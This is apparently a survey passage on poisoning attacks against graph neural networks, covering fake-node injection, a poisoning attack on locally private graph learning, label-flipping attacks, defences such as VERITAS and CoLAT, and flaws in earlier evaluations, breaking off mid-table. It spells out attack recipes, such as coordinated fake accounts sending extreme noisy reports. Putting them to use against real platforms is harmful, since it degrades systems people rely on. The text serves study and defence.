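In a separate test, Ma and colleagues had a model classify thousands of copies of the poisoned graph, each with about 40% of its edges randomly deleted, and took a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, deleting any single edge is guaranteed not to change the result. On PubMed, the model classified 69% of nodes correctly with this guarantee when using TAPE, compared with 34% when using simple features. The guarantee covers only edges deleted after training, whereas Metattack works before training and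 mostly adds edges.

The filter applies the same idea as Jaccard-GCN to better features, and Ma and colleagues report no attack designed to get past it. An attacker could compute embeddings with a public model and add edges only between papers whose embeddings are similar enough to pass. That may be harder than evading a word filter, because papers with similar embeddings are usually in the same class, which leaves fewer harmful edges to choose from.

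## Attackers who control only their own accounts

Metattack can add or remove a link between any two nodes. On a social network, that means changing friendships between users the attacker doesn't control. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* that an outsider would have to hack those users' accounts, break into the database, or persuade the users to change their own links. Registering new accounts is much easier. A node injection attack adds fake nodes and leaves the existing nodes and the links among them unchanged.

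If the graph has $N$ nodes and the attacker adds $m$, the poisoned graph is

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\B^\top&C\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_{\mathrm{new}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $B$ records links between old and new nodes, and $C$ records links among the new ones. The attacker chooses $B$, $C$ and the new features $X_{\mathrm{new}}$, but can't alter $A$ or $X$. Adding 28 fake nodes to Cora-ML, or 1% of the graph, gives the attacker about 79,000 possible links to choose from, compared with 3.9 million node pairs for Metattack. The budget usually limits the number of fake nodes and their links.

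Existing nodes are still vulnerable, because fake neighbours' features are included in their averages. If a paper has three links, adding a fake fourth link reduces the weight of its own features from 1/4 to 1/5.

How realistic the attack is depends mostly on $B$. A new paper can cite any earlier one, but on a network with friend requests, a real person must accept each link in $B$.

### Adding fake nodes one link at a time

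Sun and colleagues designed NIPA to lower accuracy across all unlabelled nodes. The attacker sees the clean graph and the training labels. The fake nodes join the training set with labels the attacker chooses, which is a strong assumption if the victim assigns the labels.

NIPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. Each move has these steps:

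1. Choose a fake node.
2. Choose any other node, old or fake, and link the two.
3. Choose a label for the fake node.
4. Train a simulated victim on the new graph. The reward is +1 if its error on a validation set has risen and −1 otherwise.

The program makes moves until the edge budget runs out, then starts again from the clean graph. Over many rounds, three neural networks learn to predict the long-term reward of each choice. Splitting a move into three choices (fake node, partner and label) makes the search manageable. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, there are about 556,000 possible combinations, but only about 2,900 options across the three choices. NIPA simulates the victim's retraining after every link instead of using meta-gradients.

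To keep the graph's density roughly unchanged, Sun and colleagues give the fake nodes the same average number of links as the original nodes. The edge budget is $\Delta=r\,|V|\,\bar d$, where $|V|$ is the number of original nodes, $\bar d$ is their average number of links, and $r$ is the ratio of fake nodes to original ones. Because each edge has two ends, the original graph has only $|V|\,\bar d/2$ edges, so adding 1% more nodes allows about 2% more edges.

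The table shows a GCN's accuracy after training on the poisoned graph. The random baseline also adds fake nodes, but with random links and labels.

| Graph | Clean | Random, 1% fake nodes | NIPA, 1% | Random, 10% | NIPA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| Cora-ML | 85.4 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| PubMed | 85.6 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 77.0 | 69.0 |

The fake nodes are present only during training, so the damage must come from distorted weights. Choosing their labels adds little to the damage. With random labels, accuracy on Cora-ML under NIPA at 10% is 72.1%, about two points higher than with chosen labels.

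Attacks seem to be weaker when the attacker can't change existing edges. NIPA reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 74.6% by adding 5% fake nodes, and so about 10% more edges. Metattack reduced it to about 65.5% by changing 10% of the edges, although the two experiments split the data differently.

NIPA's method for disguising the features of fake nodes is less convincing than its density rule. Each fake node gets the average feature vector plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which Sun and colleagues describe as similar to the clean features. But if a feature is 1 when a paper contains a word and 0 when it doesn't, this noise gives the fake paper fractional or negative values for nearly every word. With Cora-ML's 2,879 features, the noise vector has a length of about 54, while the feature vector of a paper containing 50 of the words has a length of about 7. The noise alone may explain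 much of the damage from random links.

Sun and colleagues checked only link statistics, which can't reveal unusual node features. On Cora-ML, the power-law exponent changed little, from 1.885 to 1.868 with 1% fake nodes and 1.840 with 10%. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally links are distributed, rose from 0.397 to 0.463 with 10% fake nodes.

### Why fake neighbours tend to stand out

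*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* explains why injected nodes often look out of place. Suppose an edge-changing attacker would link nodes *u* and *v*. An injection attacker can instead add a fake node *w*, link it to both, and choose its features so that the prediction for *u* changes in the same way. The attacker can then adjust *w*'s features to do more damage. The paper proves that, against a fixed, undefended linearised GCN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge attack, using a budget no larger than the edge attack's.

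The same adjustments make *w* less and less similar to *u*. The paper measures this with a form of homophily that needs no labels, the cosine similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours:

$$h_u=\cos\left(\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}},\;X_u\right).$$

A defender can delete edges between dissimilar nodes, as Jaccard-GCN does. In the paper's idealised setting, a threshold of zero can remove all the fake edges while keeping some of the edges that an edge-changing attacker would have added, so injection can do less damage than edge changes.

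An attacker who expects such a filter can trade some damage for camouflage. The paper's method, called the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w}h_w,$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ fake nodes. A larger $\lambda$ makes them resemble their neighbours more.

The table gives results for ATDGIA, an injection attack that uses a simple formula to choose vulnerable targets. Each figure is the accuracy of the best defence in its group. The hardened models add measures such as adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples.

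| Graph | Filters, clean | Filters, attack without HAO | Filters, attack with HAO | Hardened models, clean | Hardened models, attack with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 42.2 | 87.3 | 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 61.1 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| Computers (products) | 93.2 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 93.3 | 84.6 |
| Arxiv (papers) | 70.8 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 71.4 | 64.3 |

On Cora, the attack lowered the best filter's accuracy by less than three points without camouflage and by more than 43 with it. Camouflage somewhat weakens the attack against an undefended GCN, and more so as $\lambda$ increases. But across all the models tested on Cora, including undefended ones, HAO lowered the average accuracy under this attack from 61.1% to 58.1%, so camouflage helped the attacker overall.

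These are evasion attacks, so the results show that similarity filters can be fooled, but not how much camouflaged nodes would distort training.

### Camouflage in a poisoning attack

*Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that poisons a graph with camouflaged fake nodes. The attack trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces features for the fake nodes, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those nodes from real ones. The generator is also trained to increase the victim model's loss, while another part of the attack learns which links to add.

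COPOD, a general-purpose outlier detector, detected all the fake nodes with random features but only 12% of the camouflaged ones. The attack raised the victim's error from 15.0% to 48.8% on Cora and from 12.2% to 51.6% on PubMed.

On Cora, learning the links increased the error far more than learning the features. The error was 21.5% with random features and random links, 23.0% when only the features were learned, and 43.0% when only the links were learned. A detector that examines only features therefore ignores the links, which account for most of the increase in error.

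The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report adding 20 fake nodes, but also say that fake nodes made up at most 0.44% of each graph, which would be about 11 on Cora. On PubMed, NIPA used about 197 fake nodes and reduced accuracy by only three points. A few dozen fake nodes could do so much more damage if each had many links, which is possible because the attack penalises extra links but doesn't fix the number per node. The attacker also uses the victim's gradients and real nodes to train the discriminator, and can't get either by registering an account.

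Homophily is an even weaker sign of an attack when the attacker uses real accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an attack that adds existing users to other graphs without changing their features, though the task is to classify whole graphs rather than nodes. Homophily didn't fall significantly, and for most of the models it rose as the attack grew. No attacked test graph had lower homophily than the lowest in the training graphs, so a simple homophily threshold would have missed the attack.

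### Poisoning a system that collects noisy data

A defender needs to see users' features to compare them. In locally private graph learning, each user's device adds noise to the user's profile before sending it, so the server never receives the original. The GNN's averaging cancels some of the noise. The noise protects users' privacy from the server, but also makes it harder for the server to check what they send.

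The standard guarantee is local differential privacy. A noise mechanism $\mathcal M$ satisfies it with privacy budget $\epsilon$ if, for any two profiles $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(x)=y]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(x')=y].$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, one profile is at most about 1% more likely than another to produce any given report. "Budget" here means the privacy budget, not a limit on the attacker's changes.

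He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Devil's Hand*, describe what they call the first poisoning attack on such systems. The attacker knows the noise mechanism, which is public, but not the GNN's architecture or weights, or the targets' features, labels or neighbours. The attacker does need to know the graph's average number of links to match it. The attack works as follows:

1. Register fake accounts, at most as many as there are targets.
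2. Link each target to exactly one fake account, reusing the accounts in rotation.
3. Link the fake accounts to one another at random, with a probability that keeps the graph's average number of links unchanged.
4. Have every fake account report the most extreme values that the noise mechanism can produce, in the same positions of the feature vector, along with a random label.

The attacker never trains a surrogate or computes a gradient. The victim trains after the fake accounts have sent their reports.

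The default experiments target 9% of the users, with 0.8 fake accounts per target. On Cora, this means about 244 targets, 195 fake accounts and 380 new links. The numbers of nodes and edges each grow by about 7%.

The default noise mechanism allows surprisingly large numbers. At $\epsilon=0.01$, each user reports just one randomly chosen feature and sends zero for the rest. The mechanism replaces the true value with a random number between $-s$ and $s$, where

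$$s=\frac{e^{\epsilon/2}+1}{e^{\epsilon/2}-1}\approx 400,$$

and multiplies it by the number of features to compensate for the ones left out. On Cora, which has 1,433 features, an honest user may report any number up to about 573,000, and a fake account always reports that maximum, with a plus or minus sign.

The table gives a GCN's accuracy at this setting, before and after the attack.

| Graph | Targets | All test nodes |
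|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.2 → 66.1 | 77.3 → 62.1 |
| Citeseer | 76.4 → 62.9 | 64.5 → 60.4 |
| PubMed | 81.4 → 74.3 | 79.1 → 74.3 |
| LastFM | 89.2 → 79.1 | 82.5 → 77.2 |
| Twitch | 61.2 → 58.4 | 53.4 → 51.6 |
| Facebook | 89.1 → 81.2 | 88.4 → 83.2 |

On Cora, overall accuracy fell by 15 points. The targets make up 9% of the nodes and account for less than two of those points, so most of the loss came from users with no fake neighbour. On Citeseer, overall accuracy fell by only about four points, but the targets account for less than a third of that loss. Twitch has only two classes, and the model was barely better than guessing even before the attack.

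Other models sometimes did worse. On LastFM, a music network, GraphSAGE's accuracy on the targets fell from 81.8% to 54.8%. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', which helped it resist Metattack when those features came from a good language model, but here a node's own features are almost pure noise.

The features contain so little information that most of the original accuracy probably came from the links and labels. The random labels on the fake accounts may therefore matter as much as their extreme reports. He and colleagues compare the attack with no attack, but not with fake accounts that report ordinary noise, so the results don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the reports.

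Stronger privacy made the attack more effective. In one comparison, the average loss of accuracy was 3% at $\epsilon=1$ and 8.4% at $\epsilon=0.01$. The limit $s$ rises from about 4 to about 400 between these settings to allow for the larger noise that honest users add, so fake users can send larger numbers too.

### Whether the server could notice

He and colleagues looked for signs of the attack in the homophily distribution, in the communities that an algorithm detected in the graph, and in clusters of similar features, but found none. Homophily is a poor signal at this privacy level because two honest neighbours who each report one random feature will rarely choose the same one.

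A simpler check, counting the reports for each feature, should work better at finding the fake accounts. On Cora, honest users send about two reports per feature on average, but the attack sends about 195 extra reports for a single feature. The attacker could avoid detection this way by spreading the reports across features, but He and colleagues conclude from their analysis that identical positions do the most damage. Every fake account also reports exactly the maximum value, which an honest user has almost no chance of doing under the default mechanism. This clue would not help with the multi-bit mechanism, another of the three they tested, because its honest reports are always either the minimum or the maximum.

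### A defence that asks users about each other

*Trust-But-Verify* (He, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a defence called VERITAS. Each user rates every other user from 0 to 5, where 0 means no link and 5 means the most trust. The user's device randomises the ratings before sending them. With the default settings, each rating has a 96.7% chance of staying the same and otherwise changes to one of the other five values.

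The server then looks for one-sided trust. For each account, it averages the difference between the ratings the account gives and those it receives. A fake account that rates its neighbours 5 and receives ratings of 1 has a score of 4 before the noise, while an honest account should score about 0. The server removes accounts with high scores and then reduces the noise in the remaining data. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give fake accounts negative scores, so this is probably a misprint.)

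The table gives accuracy when fake accounts equal 1% of the users. The undefended model trains on the same poisoned data.

| Model | Setting | Cora | Citeseer | LastFM | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Undefended | 69.2 | 67.6 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| GraphSAGE | VERITAS | 75.7 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| GAT | Undefended | 67.4 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| GAT | VERITAS | 71.8 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 |

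The gains are between 3.9 and 6.5 points. The comparison doesn't include accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the damage VERITAS repaired. Some of the gain comes from noise reduction, which could help even without fake accounts. In a separate test, removing the account-pruning stage lowered accuracy more than removing the noise reduction did.

These figures can't be compared with those in *Devil's Hand*. On Twitch, the undefended GraphSAGE model reached 72.7% on poisoned data here, but 54.7% on clean data in the earlier paper. The privacy settings differ, and VERITAS was tested on Cora with about 27 fake accounts instead of about 195.

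The published score is also vulnerable to noise, because every user sends a rating for every other user and even a small chance of error creates many false links. On Cora, a typical account has about four real neighbours, but noise would add about 170 more, because the formula counts anyone who appears on either user's list. Averaging over all of them would reduce a typical fake account's expected score from about 4 to less than 0.1, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.25 in an honest account's score. Counting only pairs who list each other would leave about three false neighbours and solve most of the problem. The pruning stage helped in the experiments, so the code may differ from the formula.

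A bigger uncertainty is how people would rate fake accounts. He and colleagues assume that honest users notice something odd and give low ratings. But the attack works only if those users have accepted a stranger's friend request, and some might rate the stranger highly. The attacker could also have the fake accounts give low ratings to match the ones they get, which would remove the difference that VERITAS measures. Two of the four test graphs are citation networks, whose nodes are papers that can't rate anyone, so the experiments must have used artificial ratings there.

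### Correct labels and deletion requests

Fake accounts can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor attack. The usual method attaches the trigger to some training nodes and changes their labels to the attacker's chosen class, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker who controls only a few accounts may be unable to change labels. A clean-label backdoor doesn't require this, because it attaches the trigger only to training nodes that already belong to the chosen class. Checking the labels won't reveal the attack, but the model is less likely to learn the trigger because the nodes' real features already predict their class.

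An attacker can also do harm by asking a company to delete fake accounts. When people ask for their data to be deleted, the company may use an approximate "unlearning" method that adjusts the model's weights without retraining it from scratch. Attacks proposed in 2026 use fake nodes that damage the model when the attacker requests their deletion. The damage comes from errors in the approximate update. Full retraining would prevent it, because removing the fake nodes restores the original graph.

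### What an outsider could realistically do

Some attackers take over existing accounts instead of creating new ones. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) assumes an attacker who can change the features of only a few nodes, chosen from a limited set, and can't see the model's weights or predictions. Choosing nodes by an importance score similar to PageRank greatly increased the model's loss but added few errors, because each additional node had less effect. Adjusting the selection for these diminishing returns caused substantially more errors. Limited access therefore doesn't make a model safe, and the increase in loss can be a poor measure of how many predictions an attack changes.

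Of the injection attacks on training data, the one in *Devil's Hand* assumes the least knowledge, but it needs many accounts. It adds fake accounts equal to 7% of the users, which is 195 on Cora and would be seven million on a network with 100 million users. Real people on that network would have to accept about nine million friend requests. An attacker who only wants to lower overall accuracy can use whichever links people accept, but one who wants to affect particular users needs those users to accept.

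Small benchmarks leave out most of the obstacles an attacker would face, such as identity checks at registration, limits on friend requests, and users who report suspicious accounts. None of these injection papers tests a live fraud or bot detector, so the accuracy losses they report don't show how well the attacks would work against one.

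## Label flipping and the flaws found in its evaluations

A label-flipping attack gives some training nodes the wrong class and leaves the nodes, links and features unchanged. This is often easier than planting links, because the labels in a training set usually come from other people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*, warn about labels collected from external sources, as in recommendation systems. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, add crowd workers, data scraped from the internet, and joint training projects where any participant can submit labels. For example, if a social network trains its spam filter on user reports, a spammer can file false ones. Some people falsify their own data for a more benign reason, to keep an attribute private. The attack fails if trusted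 staff assign every label.

Labels are also scarce, so each one tends to matter more than a single link. In Lingam and colleagues' experiments, the victim model trains on labels for 140 of the 2,810 papers in Cora-ML. Each label can be flipped to any of the six other classes, so there are 840 possible single flips, compared with 3.9 million node pairs for an edge attack.

A false label is hard to spot in a citation graph such as Cora-ML, because checking a paper's topic means reading the paper. Measuring homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, does little to help. When one of the strongest attacks flipped 10% of the labels in Cora-ML, homophily fell only from 82% to 79%.

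To measure the harm one flip can do, Lingam and colleagues cut Cora-ML down to 93 papers in three classes and tried every possible flip. On average over ten random splits, the worst flip lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%. The small scale probably exaggerates the effect. One flip changed 5% of the 19 training labels, and the test set had only 55 papers. The worst result from several dozen retrainings also partly reflects random variation between them.

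### How labels remove the inner problem

An attacker can't try every combination of label flips on a larger graph with a larger budget, so it needs to predict how the victim model's weights will respond to the flips. For a simplified victim model, an explicit formula gives this response.

Take the linearised GCN and replace its cross-entropy loss with squared error. Let $\hat X=\hat A^2X$ be the smoothed features, with rows $\hat X_l$ for the labelled nodes and $\hat X_u$ for the unlabelled ones. Let $H$ be the table of training labels, which has a 1 in the column of each node's class and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

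$$\|\hat X_l\theta-H\|^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda>0$ penalises large weights. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\hat X_l^\top(\hat X_l\theta-H)+\lambda\theta=0$. Solving for the weights and multiplying by the features of the unlabelled nodes gives

$$\theta^*=(\hat X_l^\top\hat X_l+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top H,\qquad \hat X_u\theta^*=QH,\qquad Q=\hat X_u(\hat X_l^\top\hat X_l+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top.$$

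The matrix $Q$ doesn't depend on the labels, so the attacker can compute it once and then calculate the exact effect of any set of flips on this model without retraining. An attacker who changes edges can't do this, because each change alters $Q$.

The entry $Q_{il}$ is the influence of training label $l$ on test node $i$. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of a node's score decides its class. Three training nodes have labels +1, +1 and −1. Two test nodes truly belong to class +1, and their rows of $Q$ are (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.3). On the clean labels, the first test node scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the second scores 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.3. The summed margin, the total score in favour of the true class, is 1.0.

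| Labels flipped | Score of test node 1 | Score of test node 2 | Summed margin | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | 2 |

Flipping label 2 lowers the summed margin by 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6, and flipping label 1 lowers it by 2 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 1.4. Flipping label 3 would help the victim. In general, with $y_l$ for a training label and $y_i$ for the true class of a test node, a flip changes the summed margin by

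$$c_l=-2\,y_l\sum_i Q_{il}\,y_i.$$

These changes add up, so an attacker who may flip $k$ labels flips those with the $k$ most negative values of $c_l$. Unlike Nettack's greedy search, this selection cannot miss a pair of perturbations that work well only together.

The drawback is that the summed margin is only a proxy for the number of errors. Flipping either label 1 or label 2 causes one error, but the sum is larger for label 2 because flipping it pushes the second node further past the boundary than an error requires. Counting errors exactly would make choosing the flips a hard combinatorial problem again.

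### Three earlier attacks and what they approximate

*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) attacks label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels from node to node. The paper builds the graph from the features, linking nodes $i$ and $j$ with strength $\exp(-\gamma\|x_i-x_j\|^2)$. The predictions are again a fixed matrix times the labels, so the inner problem has an exact solution.

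The attack tries to maximise the number of errors, which makes the outer problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Greedy search did worse at larger budgets, so the attack instead gives each label a probability of being flipped and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, three flips cut accuracy from 98.46% to 50%. On a text dataset with 1,000 labels, it took about 30 flips to reach the same level. The attacker hardly needed the true test labels, since guessed ones nearly always led to the same flips. However, when the victim is a GNN, the attack ignores the graph's actual links.

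LafAK, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses the linearised GCN and squared loss derived above, and replaces the error count with a smooth function so that it can use gradients. It handles only two classes, so on a graph with more, it flips labels between the two most common ones. Zhang (2021), in the Chinese-language article *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御*, says that overfitting to the flipped nodes is a key reason for the damage. The accompanying defence, CP, therefore makes the model predict each node's community as well as its class.

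*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) presents the maximum gradient attack, which ignores the victim's neural network and attacks only label propagation. It finds the labels with the largest gradients and changes them to the highest-numbered class. Class numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the classes would change the attack. A version that used only features, without the links, worked about as well as versions that used the graph. Liu, Huang and Yi reported that the attack was as effective as LafAK, but they kept every victim model at its default settings.

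Some attacks need no model of the victim. The simplest flips labels at random, and another flips the labels of the nodes with the most links. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the second method against systems that add noise to users' data. The attacker changes the labels before the system adds the noise.

### Six flaws in the evaluations

Lingam and colleagues re-examined these attacks and found that earlier experiments had not given the victim realistic data or a realistic chance to defend itself. They identified six flaws in those experiments and proposed a remedy for each.

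The most important flaw was that earlier papers used class-equalised splits, which give every class the same number of training labels even though some classes are much more common than others. Drawing the labelled nodes at random weakened the learning-based attacks by up to 17 percentage points, while random flips lost less of their effect. LafAK and the label propagation attack flip labels between the most common classes. A random sample contains more labels from those classes, so the model can learn the boundary between them more reliably.

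Untuned models were the second most important flaw. Earlier studies trained on poisoned labels with settings, such as the learning rate, that had been chosen for clean labels. Trying only 20 combinations of settings restored much of the lost accuracy, especially at high budgets. After this tuning, the maximum gradient attack was no better than random flips when 5% or 15% of the labels were flipped. A real victim could easily tune the model this way, since one combination took about 16 seconds on Cora-ML with an older graphics card.

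Earlier studies also tested only undefended victims. Models designed for noisy labels resisted these attacks somewhat better, so the remedy is to include them.

The fourth flaw is that earlier experiments poisoned the training labels but left the validation labels correct. A validation set is labelled data that the trainer holds back to choose settings and decide when to stop. A victim with correct validation labels could discard the suspicious training set and train on the validation set instead. When Lingam and colleagues did this with 20 clean labels per class, a GCN reached 85.3% on Cora-ML, and no attack on the discarded labels could affect it. They corrected the flaw by poisoning the whole pool of labels before dividing it into training and validation sets, which made every attack stronger.

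The validation sets were also too large. On Cora-ML, they contained 500 labels and the training sets only 140, whereas a real victim would use most of those labels for training. The corrected evaluation uses 140 labels for each. Having fewer validation labels makes tuning less reliable, which should favour the attacker. With a 10% budget, the attacker now flips 28 of the 280 labels, about half of them in the training set.

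The sixth flaw was that evaluations did not report standard deviations across splits. GNN accuracy varies considerably with the choice of labelled nodes, so a small difference between two attacks may be due to chance. Lingam and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over ten splits, which helps readers judge which differences to take seriously.

Together, the remedies reduced LafAK's measured damage on Cora-ML by an average of about nine percentage points across models. On Citeseer and PubMed, however, LafAK sometimes did more damage under the corrected procedure, which no longer gives the victim clean validation labels.

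### New attacks under the corrected evaluation

Lingam and colleagues also propose two kinds of attack. The first uses the matrix $Q$ from above with any number of classes and minimises the test nodes' total score for their true classes. They prove that an ordinary linear-programming solver finds the best set of flips exactly. SGC-BIN, the strongest version, only swaps labels between two classes. The second kind, NTK-BIN, also swaps labels between two classes but uses a formula for how an infinitely wide GCN would train.

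The second kind, META, differentiates through training as Metattack does, but it uses the actual victim model instead of a linear surrogate. It samples randomly to turn probabilities into definite flips while keeping a usable gradient.

The table gives the victim's accuracy on Cora-ML under the old and corrected evaluations.

| Labels flipped | LafAK, old | LafAK, corrected | META, old | META, corrected | SGC-BIN, old | SGC-BIN, corrected |
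|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.4 | 76.4 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| 15% | 58.9 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 59.8 |
| 20% | 55.9 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

The flaws changed the ranking of the attacks as well as the measured damage. At a 5% budget, META was the strongest of the three attacks under the old evaluation and the weakest under the corrected one. SGC-BIN had no advantage over LafAK at 5%, but led by about eight points at 20%.

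Although META uses the real victim model, it does less damage than an attack on a linear approximation. Lingam and colleagues argue that this is because they can solve the linear problem exactly, whereas META gets stuck on poor solutions. META also simulates only 15 training steps, while the victim may train for up to 1,000.

SGC-BIN needs less information than the main experiments give it. Replacing the true test labels with a model's predictions made almost no difference. An attacker who didn't know the links could build a substitute graph by connecting each paper to the 20 with the most similar features. At a 10% budget, this reduced accuracy to 74.8%. With the real graph, SGC-BIN reduced it to 69.5% and LafAK to 74.0%.

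The attack also works on Arxiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers. With 5% of the labels flipped, it reduced accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 55.6% for the label propagation attack and 66.9% for random flips. But at 3%, the label propagation attack did slightly more damage. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, random flips at the most connected nodes did as much damage as the best new attack at a 5% budget, but far less at larger budgets.

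Defences designed for random label noise gave little protection against the new attacks. RTGNN, which tries to find and correct false labels during training, was reported to cope with up to 40% of labels flipped at random between fixed pairs of classes. The new attacks severely damaged its performance by flipping 10% of labels.

### Why flips between two classes can do more harm

An attacker who may use every class can also carry out any attack limited to two classes, so the best unrestricted attack on the real victim must be at least as harmful as the best two-class attack. In the experiments, though, the two-class versions usually did more damage.

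One reason is that the unrestricted attack fits the approximation too closely. Lingam and colleagues computed both attacks for a model trained with squared loss, then trained the same model with cross-entropy, as a real victim would. With 20% of the labels flipped, the switch raised accuracy by 8.4 points under the unrestricted attack and lowered it by 0.8 under the two-class attack. Much of the unrestricted attack's success therefore depended on the model being trained with squared loss.

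A similar problem arises with tuning. Against an untuned GCN at a 15% budget, the unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to 59.1% and the two-class attack to 65.5%, but against tuned models the two-class attack was stronger. Its corrected figure in the table above, 59.8%, is also lower than the 65.5% for the untuned GCN, so tuning may have lowered accuracy here. This could happen because tuning now relies on validation labels that are partly false.

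False labels are also more likely to outnumber the true one when they all go to the same wrong class. Suppose a model is trained on 20 similar papers from the same class, and the attacker mislabels six of them. If the six false labels go to six different classes, the true class leads each of them by 14 to 1. If they all go to one wrong class, the lead is only 14 to 6, and a slightly uneven sample could reverse it.

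More generally, let the attacker flip each label with probability $\epsilon$ and spread the flips evenly over $s$ wrong classes. The true label remains the most common as long as $1-\epsilon>\epsilon/s$, or

$$\epsilon<\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

The limit is 50% with one wrong class and about 86% with six. Lingam and colleagues prove that, for random flips, using one wrong class per true class minimises the accuracy of the best possible classifier trained on the false labels. The proof doesn't cover flips that an attacker chooses carefully, so the evidence for those is experimental.

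### A defence that flips labels during training

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, proposed CoLAT, a defence that deliberately changes labels while the model trains. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second GNN, the detector, so that linked nodes with the same label get similar representations and linked nodes with different labels get dissimilar ones.
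3. Score each labelled node by how badly it fits its neighbours, and select the worst few per cent.
4. Give each selected node the label that most increases the classifier's loss, and return to step 1.

(The published formula for step 2 compares the labels at both ends of every edge, but most nodes have no label. On Cora-ML, only about 20 of the roughly 8,000 edges would join two training nodes. The detector presumably uses predicted labels for the rest, though the paper doesn't specify this.)

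The table gives a GCN's accuracy with 10% and 30% of the labels flipped. NTK, a two-class attack, and SMulti, a multi-class attack, both come from Lingam and colleagues' work. "Best older" is the best result in each case among four earlier defences, including CP and RTGNN.

| Graph and attack | Undefended, 10% | Best older, 10% | CoLAT, 10% | Undefended, 30% | Best older, 30% | CoLAT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
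| Cora-ML, NTK | 64.7 | 67.3 | 77.7 | 46.3 | 46.6 | 53.4 |
| Cora-ML, SMulti | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 35.6 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| Citeseer, NTK | 67.2 | 68.9 | 72.9 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Citeseer, SMulti | 67.4 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| PubMed, NTK | 69.4 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 76.4 |
| PubMed, SMulti | 74.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 71.1 |

CoLAT does best in all but one row, and by a wide margin at 30%. With clean labels, it is slightly more accurate than the undefended GCN on all three graphs. Some of the other methods may have been poorly configured, since RTGNN reached only 63% on clean Cora-ML, about 20 points below the undefended GCN.

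CoLAT's gains don't come mainly from cleaning the data. In one run on Cora-ML with 28 false labels, it corrected ten but gave wrong labels to 13 nodes that had been labelled correctly. Accuracy rose by 12 points even though the number of false labels grew to 31. Bissessur and colleagues argue that constantly changing the labels makes the model less sensitive to any particular set of false ones. A comparison under NTK at 20% supports this. Using the detector once to correct labels before training gained only about one point, while the full method gained 13.

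The choice of which nodes to relabel also matters. When CoLAT changed the labels that best fitted their neighbours, accuracy under NTK at 10% was 57.4%, lower than with no defence.

This dependence on neighbours is a weakness on graphs without homophily. On a graph of Amazon products where linked items often have different ratings, CoLAT reduced accuracy on clean labels from 44.1% to 38.9%. Under SMulti at 30%, accuracy was also slightly lower with CoLAT than with no defence.

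Bissessur and colleagues say that they follow Lingam and colleagues' evaluation procedure. The next table compares their set-up with the six flaws.

| Flaw | Set-up in the CoLAT experiments |
|---|---|
| Oversized validation set | Avoided on the three main graphs, which have equal training and validation sets |
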